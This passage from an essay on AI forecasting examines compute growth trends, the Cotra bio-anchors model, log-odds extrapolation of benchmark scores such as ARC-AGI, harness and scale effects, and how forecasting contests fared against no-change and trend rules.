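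| 3.6× (later estimate) | 1.3× (Cotra) | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| 2.8× (Cotra) | 3.0× (later estimate) | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| 3.6× (later estimate) | 3.0× (later estimate) | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes nine of the ten years. The report's own date was in the 2050s rather than 2042 because Cotra expected growth in spending to slow eventually. In 2023 Davidson published a version that also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. Cotra had given dates that early a chance of less than 10%.

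The 30% came largely from one paper. In 2020 Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute six image models needed to match AlexNet, and found that the amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure, reasoning that researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark than for general ability, and said that the estimate was the part of the model with the least research behind it. Later work found that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than at the frontier. Almost no other measurements existed in 2020, and using the 68% unchanged would have moved the simplified forecast only from 2042 to 2038, which makes it less likely that Cotra chose 30% to produce a respectable date.

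At the time, critics mostly attacked the anchors. One of them covered all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* takes this as a sign that the whole procedure was disconnected from reality, and objects that averaging doesn't help if the method that generates the estimates is broken. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. He is right about the arithmetic, since a tenfold error in the compute needed shifts the formula's date by less than two years at Cotra's growth rate and by one year at the actual rate. But we can't tell from the formula whether any amount of compute in that range is enough for AGI.

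The critics also disagree about reasoning models. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* argues that reasoning models were such a paradigm, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with less than ten times the training compute, whereas earlier generations had needed a hundred times. One reply to it is that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can bring a one-off gain of perhaps two years but can't replace growth in training. If so, the change was too small to explain a 20-year error, though it would still make a forecast of next year's models badly wrong.

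The most useful criticism now seems to be from Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who objected that the model treated important growth rates as single fixed numbers. If Cotra had allowed algorithmic progress to be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, an early date would have looked much less surprising. The 2030 date is still a forecast, and so far only the growth rates can be checked against results.

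### Several kinds of compute

By late 2026 Epoch AI was publishing so many series on computing power that the growth rate depended on which one was used. In October it reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated 4.6-fold growth in the capacity for running AI agents, as opposed to training them.

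| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Capacity for running agents | one year | 4.6× | 5.5 months | Li |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Total capacity of all AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
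| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Total capacity of Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months | Epoch AI |

Some of these differences come from the period measured. Sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. A forecaster who extended that rate from the end of 2023 would have expected quarterly sales to be 88 times higher by mid-2026, but they were about ten times higher. The 2023 surge still inflates the average growth of the total stock since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to that rate. Epoch AI sees hints that sales growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

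Other differences are physical. Running a model for users depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes both along with arithmetic speed. Newer chips have improved a lot on these, which is why capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster can't tell from a single year's change how much was trend and how much was one good chip generation.

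Training compute, in the top row of the table, can't grow faster than the hardware indefinitely. If the best supercomputers improve 2.5-fold a year and training runs grow fivefold, the remaining factor of two has to come from other sources, such as longer runs, fuller use of the machines or several sites working together. A three-month run that doubled in length every year would last four years after four doublings.

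Companies also move compute between uses, which can reverse the trend in one use while the total grows. If a developer's compute triples from 100 units to 300 while the share for pretraining falls from 60% to 15%, pretraining compute drops from 60 units to 45. Something like this happened in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Reinforcement learning offered similar gains for much less compute, and chips were scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a pretraining run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company needed them for experiments and serving users.

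Total compute never stopped growing, though many people took the smaller run as proof that scaling had ended. Transformer reports that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the trend, with more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You didn't expect a 10^27 pretraining run until 2027, so that forecast is still open. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so serving users may continue to compete with training for chips.

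### How far ahead the trend is usable

For forecasts a year or so ahead, data centres already under construction are better evidence than any trend line. Large data centres take two or three years to build, so most of those that will open in 2027 were already under way in 2026. In October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel counted more than 24 gigawatts of capacity at 40 sites in advanced construction, all due in 2027 (*Datacenters 2027*). They were responding to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had guessed that the whole world would add about 25 gigawatts that year, while their firm forecast 43. Their firm sells data on these projects and has an interest in showing that its numbers are right. Still, the count makes Gerstner's figure look low unless many of those sites are delayed, and even these competing forecasts differ by less than a factor of two.

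Over two or three years, a forecaster has to rely on a growth rate, and the choice of data series starts to matter. Growth rates of 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year give totals that differ by a factor of two after two years and six after five. The error formula for technology trends would widen the range further. The range should be wider still for frontier training runs, since a company can double or halve the computing power used in one run by using its chips differently.

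Beyond that, the forecast depends mainly on whether the industry can fund the growth. Hardware costs for the leading supercomputers have doubled each year while performance grew 2.5-fold. If the same ratio holds for the industry, spending must double every year to sustain 2.5-fold growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. At that rate of growth, it would reach about $4 trillion in two years and $32 trillion in five, about the annual output of the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was already on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing, outside investors or new revenue.

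Individual developers can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But if a developer started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have all of it in about five years.

None of this shows when growth will slow, and forecasters who named a date have usually been too early. But it does rule out extending the nine-month doubling to 2031 without explaining who will pay $32 trillion a year, or why compute will become cheap enough that nobody needs to.

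## Forecasting benchmark scores

A forecast of computing power doesn't show what models will be able to do with it. To forecast that, most people start from benchmark scores. But unlike prices or chip counts, percentage scores have to stay between 0% and 100%.

### Why scores rise slowly and then suddenly

On a benchmark with a few easy questions, a few very hard ones and most of them in between, a weak model that improves steadily gains few points at first because it can answer only the easy questions. Its score climbs quickly once its ability reaches the middle of the range, then slowly again when only the hardest questions remain. The score therefore follows an S-curve even if ability rises at a constant rate.

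Converting scores to *log-odds* straightens the curve. If p is the share of right answers,

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, and going from 10% to 20% raises them by 0.81. The two steps are nearly the same size, although the first adds two points and the second adds ten, because each roughly doubles the number of right answers per wrong one. To make a forecast, assume that the log-odds keep rising by the same amount r each month, then convert the result back to a percentage:

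L = latest log-odds + r × months ahead

score = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

If a score starts just under 2% and gains one unit of log-odds every six months, it develops like this:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A straight line through the first two scores would give 14% at month 24 instead of 50%. A straight line through the scores at months 18 and 24 would give 119% at month 42.

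The formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes, random guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, are flawed. A forecaster can account for both limits by using ln((p − floor)/(ceiling − p)). With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a rise from 30% to 90% is 5.1 units, compared with 3.0 under the uncorrected formula.

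Low scores are also hard to measure precisely. If a model answers 2 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or 3.4 units of log-odds. At one unit every six months, that is more than a year and a half of progress. For a model that answers 50 of 100 correctly, the interval covers about five months of progress. Forecasts are least reliable when a benchmark is new and nearly every model fails it, which is when people most want them.

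Some evidence suggests that log-odds are a sensible scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gain of one unit of log-odds on MMLU corresponded to a gain of 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, so the harder test lowered every model's log-odds by about the same amount. By contrast, a gain of one percentage point on MMLU corresponded to a gain of 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. Six models are too few to settle the matter, and another S-shaped curve worked about as well.

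### How accurate the extrapolations have been

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. David Owen tested this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he found that the overall score was predictable but scores on individual tasks were not. This is partly because errors on different tasks tend to cancel out when averaged. If a forecaster typically misses by 15 points on each of 20 tasks, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the average is 3.4 points. Real errors are partly shared across tasks, so averaging helps less.

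Scores on many individual tasks don't follow a neat curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss. Only 39% came close to the expected straight line, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

A model's scores on other tests predict its score on a benchmark better than its training compute does. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open models on common benchmarks. A single number for general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers explained about 97%. They fitted S-curves to the 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of the 30 stronger ones. Predictions based on the three numbers had much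 smaller errors than those based on training compute, even on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. They also published their formulas in May 2024, before most of the models in a later test existed, and report that the predictions remained accurate.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gives error figures for a similar method. For each of 27 models, the researchers predicted benchmark scores using only data from earlier models and a few of the new model's own scores. The predictions came within 4.83 points when five scores were known and within 2.57 when ten were known. This is useful for filling gaps in a table of results, but both methods need a model that has already been built and tested, so neither can forecast how good next year's models will be.

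Pimpale and colleagues tested forecasts that start from a date. They used 38 models and six benchmarks, and compared direct predictions with predictions that first estimated the model's general ability. They measured ability either with a number computed from several benchmarks, as in Ruan's work, or with the model's *Elo rating*, which comes from users choosing between two models' replies. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

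| Starting point | Direct prediction | Through Elo rating | Through benchmark-based ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The best method missed by about eight points, which isn't impressive given that some of the test periods lasted only two months. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain because there were so few leading models.

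Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026, which we can compare with Epoch AI's end-of-2025 data. For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 87% with a well-tuned harness, and the best score was 80.9%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 16 points too low. The largest miss was on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which 1 represents a human expert baseline. They predicted 0.73, without much tuning, and the best reported score was 1.13, although that result covered only five of the seven problems. Their central forecast was that models would reach 1 around December 2026. They had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, because nearly all their data came from models that improved mainly through pretraining.

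*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a similar miss for its combined ability scale, where a line fitted up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year. The researchers chose that date as the worst case because it came just before the first reasoning models, so the small error is fairly reassuring about extrapolating average scores.

### A worked example with two ARC benchmarks

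The ARC Prize Foundation now runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that began in 2019. Two of these benchmarks make a good test of whether progress on one predicts progress on its successor.

A forecaster should first check what the scores mean. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no stated rules or goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the model takes, then squaring the result. A model could therefore finish every level and still score only 25% if it took twice as many actions as the baseline, or 1% if it took ten times as many.

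Scores also depend on the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. The gap is 6.4 units in log-odds. A forecaster should use only results from the standard harness and check that this harness did not change between results.

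The ARC-AGI-2 series starts with the 3% that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported for OpenAI's o3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025. In reviews of the new models, Mowshowitz quotes November 2026 scores of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-2 and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup.

| Benchmark | Start | End | Months | Rise in log-odds | Rise per month |
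|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, early | 3%, May 2025 | 54.2%, December 2025 | 7 | 3.6 | 0.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2, late | 54.2%, December 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 11 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| ARC-AGI-2, whole period | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 18 | 6.6 | 0.37 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, November 2026 | 8 | at least 5.9 | at least 0.74 |

A forecaster who applied ARC-AGI-2's early rate of improvement to ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, starting from 1%, would have predicted 39% for November, about half the actual score of 79%. ARC-AGI-2's rate over the whole period, which nobody knew at the time, would have given a worse forecast of 16%. At that rate, ARC-AGI-3 would have taken 16 months to reach 79%, twice as long as it did.

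ARC-AGI-1's lifetime was an even poorer guide. The benchmark appeared in 2019, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on it about six years later. Someone who expected ARC-AGI-3 to last as long would have predicted a score of 90% around 2032.

ARC-AGI-3 scores may have risen faster partly because the scoring rule squares a model's efficiency on each level. If a model were equally efficient on every level, taking the square root of its score would undo the squaring. The rise from 1% to 79% would become one from 10% to 89%, and the monthly rate would fall from 0.74 to 0.53, almost the same as ARC-AGI-2's early rate. The close match is probably a coincidence, since models don't play every level equally well. Still, a forecaster who didn't read the scoring rules could easily conclude that progress had doubled in speed.

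The early rate also gives a forecast of 99.7% for ARC-AGI-2 itself in November 2026, about four points above the actual 95.8%. Near the ceiling, an error of a few points can badly misstate how often the model fails. The forecast implies about one failure in 370 tasks, but the model failed about one in 24.

### Scores that rise without better models

The harness, meaning the software and tools around a model, can matter as much as the model. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system using the same model got 62.2%. They forecast that models would reach 90% in March 2026 with the best available software and in January 2028 with the simple tools. Spending also affects scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task, while another model scored 33.6%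 at $0.23 per task. A trend that mixes cheap and expensive runs therefore partly reflects differences in spending.

Developers also target particular tests. According to Epoch AI, many companies optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, and some people's job is to raise the score. To estimate how much this inflates results, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared benchmarks for which major developers had reported scores with those for which they hadn't. Models did better on the first group by 0.12 units of ability, or two to three months of progress at the usual rate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that targeting has a modest effect on a broad average, though it can still have a large effect on one test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in an annual contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Contestants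 build systems for that test, so their scores belong in a different series from those of general-purpose models.

People design benchmarks around what current models can't do, which makes a low starting score almost certain and can exaggerate the progress that follows. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for example, describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Suppose a designer has 1,000 questions, and a model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. The designer tries each question once and keeps the 500 or so that the model gets wrong. The model's official score is 0%, but it would get about 50% if it took the test again. Real selection is rarely this crude, but any test that designers filter against one model will be somewhat too easy for the next.

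Selection also affects which benchmarks people discuss. Once models reach a benchmark's ceiling, researchers move on to harder ones, so the average score on popular benchmarks can stay the same while models improve rapidly. A reference class of old benchmarks therefore has to include those that models still fail.

### Scales without a ceiling

Time horizons and the ECI avoid the ceiling, but the same progress can look very different on the two measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its ability scale, which became the ECI, rose by about 0.55 units a year for the leading models. Ability on this scale closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon, and a gain of 0.55 units corresponded to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon. A steady rise in ability therefore appears as exponential growth when the horizon is plotted in hours.

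Neither chart is more correct, because the units depend on how researchers chose to measure ability. The same problem arises with a single test:

| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | – | 23 | 15 | 7 |
| Gain in log-odds | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |

Progress is slowing in the second row, steady in the third and accelerating in the fourth, although the scores are identical. Thermometers have less of this problem because physics gives an independent reason to treat each degree as the same amount of heat. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI ability.

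The ECI's units come from the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. Straight lines with flat ends fitted the data equally well. If each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but an extra hour doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. The two models that upset Cotra's forecast had horizons of about five and 12 hours. If every hour counted equally, the roughly ten weeks between them would have brought more progress than all previous AI history. Counting doublings avoids that absurd result, but Fithian's findings suggest that doublings aren't equal steps either, and the gain a doubling represents can depend on the test. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's test and found that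 a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting them would have seen the trend speed up only because the test had changed.

New tests can also make progress appear to accelerate on several scales at once. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If an index gives these skills more weight just as models get better at them, progress will seem to speed up. Two indices that both rely on such tasks can then show the same acceleration without providing independent evidence of it. Independent evidence is also scarce. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon work.

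This is a good reason to reject claims that AI progress has doubled in speed if they don't specify a scale. It matters less for a forecast that a model will reach a particular score on a particular test, because anyone can check the result without deciding what a unit of ability is. Short forecasts are also safer than long ones, because a small piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so most reasonable scales give similar extrapolations over a few months. Over several years, the choice of scale can determine the forecast.

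### What to record before extrapolating

Costa argues that a forecast with a date is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system. Before fitting a curve, the forecaster should write down:

- the benchmark, its version and its scoring rule;
- the harness, the budget per task and the number of attempts allowed;
- which models count, and whether systems built for the test are among them;
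- the floor, the ceiling and the scale on which the trend is supposed to be straight;
- the past scores used, including the reason for the starting date;
- what happens to the forecast if the organisers change the test.

For a general-purpose model to score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the log-odds have to rise by 1.6 from their level at 79% in November 2026. That would take about two months at the benchmark's own average rate, giving January 2027, or six months at the rate seen late in ARC-AGI-2's progress, giving May 2027. The later date seems the better central estimate because progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed in the upper half of its score range, but this relies on only one earlier benchmark.

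## How forecasters compared with simple rules

Since 2021, several contests and surveys have recorded people's forecasts of AI progress. Most of those forecasts were too low, and some of the lowest came from people known for using base rates. To know whether a simple rule would also have done badly, someone has to calculate what it would have predicted on the same questions.

### A contest on mathematics and exam questions

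In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, the best model scored 6.9% when the forecasting contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the best model got about 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. Their errors on the other two benchmarks were smaller. Models improved somewhat faster than forecast at a video task, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

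The error on MATH came from a single model, Minerva, which Google released on the day the forecasts fell due and which scored 50.3%. A day earlier the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. Timing doesn't fully explain the error, because Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained the miss on MMLU, but not the one on MATH.

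A no-change forecast would have done worse than the forecasters. It would have been too low by 43 points on MATH and 24 on MMLU, compared with 38 and 11 for the forecasters. Both benchmarks were less than a year old, so there was no trend worth extending, and the remaining option was a reference class of earlier benchmarks. One commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested this and gave the example of LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The similarity to MATH is striking, but the commenter picked the example afterwards, and a proper reference class would include benchmarks whose scores barely changed in their first year. The contest shows that skilled forecasters were wrong about MATH, but not that a base rate was wrong, because nobody had worked one out.

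Forecasters did better in the second round. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023, based partly on overall trends and partly on a list of likely improvements and a guess at how many points each would add. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the results fell at the 41st percentile of the MATH forecast and the 66th of the MMLU forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters were far too low on MMLU again. At one point their median for 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two already published methods would give 74.2%.

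### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and the rules rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks.

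| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models caused all four, so each group made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate mistakes.

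Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast, but not that they beat trend extrapolation.

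The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, so this result doesn't show that both rules did well on AI. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the number of unlikely events that didn't happen and of variables that changed slowly. On the IMO question, the no-change rule would have wrongly predicted no gold, since no AI had won one before. For MATH, the Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021) gives the final score, and the rules are easy to apply.

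| Forecast made in 2022 for the end of 2024 | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change since Minerva | 50.3% | 44 points too low |
| Median of the tournament's experts | 80% | 15 points too low |
| Trend in log-odds since January 2021 | 99% | 4 points too high |
| Actual result | 94.8% | – |

The trend predicted better here, but it rests on only two scores, and nearly all of the rise between them came from Minerva. A forecaster who hadn't noticed Minerva would have drawn a flat line at 7%. Many of the superforecasters apparently hadn't noticed it. In the tournament's first stage, the top of their 90% range for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what a model had just achieved. Steinhardt suspects that some of them ran out of time. Their error seems to have been missing a recent result rather than trusting a base rate too much.

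### What the forecasters were reasoning from

The tournament's forecasts of training costs are more revealing, because the arguments behind them are on record. Cotra and Kelsey Piper reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, had probably cost about $60 million. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that the price of computing was also already outside the forecasters' 90% range. The 2030 forecasts look far too low as well, given that Anthropic alone now spends billions of dollars on compute each quarter.

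Comments on Cotra and Piper's post list participants' reasons for giving low figures. Some wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, and others that costs couldn't keep rising. They expected companies to cut spending, chips to get cheaper, and a shortage of text to keep language models small.

None of these reasons is a base rate. The first is a no-change forecast, and the second starts from a trend and then overrides it with a limit. People who reasoned the second way about training compute after 2018 were misled. The experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters, but discussion led them to lower those figures, which made their forecasts less accurate.

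The same superforecasters and experts were much too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not sceptical about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The no-change rule would have easily beaten both groups on carbon removal, since the industry had hardly started in 2022. No single correction, such as "expect more than the forecasters do", would have fixed their errors on both AI and climate technology.

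A crowd can also beat one simple rule and lose to another, so it matters which rule an analyst chose. Metaculus examined its own record on AI and found a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, or 0.182 when it gave more weight to people with good records. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On 88 numerical questions, the crowd's error score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for treating every permitted answer as equally likely. The crowd did better than a forecaster with no information would have, but a no-change or trend forecast would be much harder to beat.

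### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model partway through this period. Epoch AI published the results shown here, except for the last column, which gives the error of a no-change forecast. The figures in brackets use o3's scores as the starting point.

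| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error of median | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 0.53 (0.52) too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | 26 (9) points too low |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 47 points too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | 48 points too low |
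| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low | 39 (17) points too low |

The median forecasts were more accurate than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks, even when the rule's starting point includes o3's scores. Extrapolations that Pimpale and colleagues made in early 2025 provide a stricter test on three of the benchmarks. They were slightly more accurate than the medians on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but far less accurate on RE-Bench, where many respondents expected reasoning models to do especially well.

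Some respondents made their Cybench forecasts worse by reasoning that companies would avoid reporting a high score on a cybersecurity test because it would alarm people. Others didn't extend the existing trend at all, noting that the test was hard.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was good partly because of when people happened to respond, as errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 points too low, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3 had exceeded their median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over. Those who answered after the announcement were about 10 points too high.

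Respondents were well calibrated on these benchmarks. Their 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. For AI companies' revenue, the ranges contained the result only 58% of the time. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's 3.4-fold growth to that figure would have given about $22 billion, roughly halving the error, measured as a ratio. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed it would grow two- or threefold.

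The forecasters did worse on other real-world questions. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts was 0.26, no better than saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

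These respondents weren't typical, since most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those with such early dates predicted benchmark results no better than the rest, so the group's success doesn't show that its longer-range views are right.

### The expert panel and the researcher surveys

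Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd is on the panel and was more optimistic than most of the other members.

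- On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. Models reached 53% a year early.
- Most of the panel expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.

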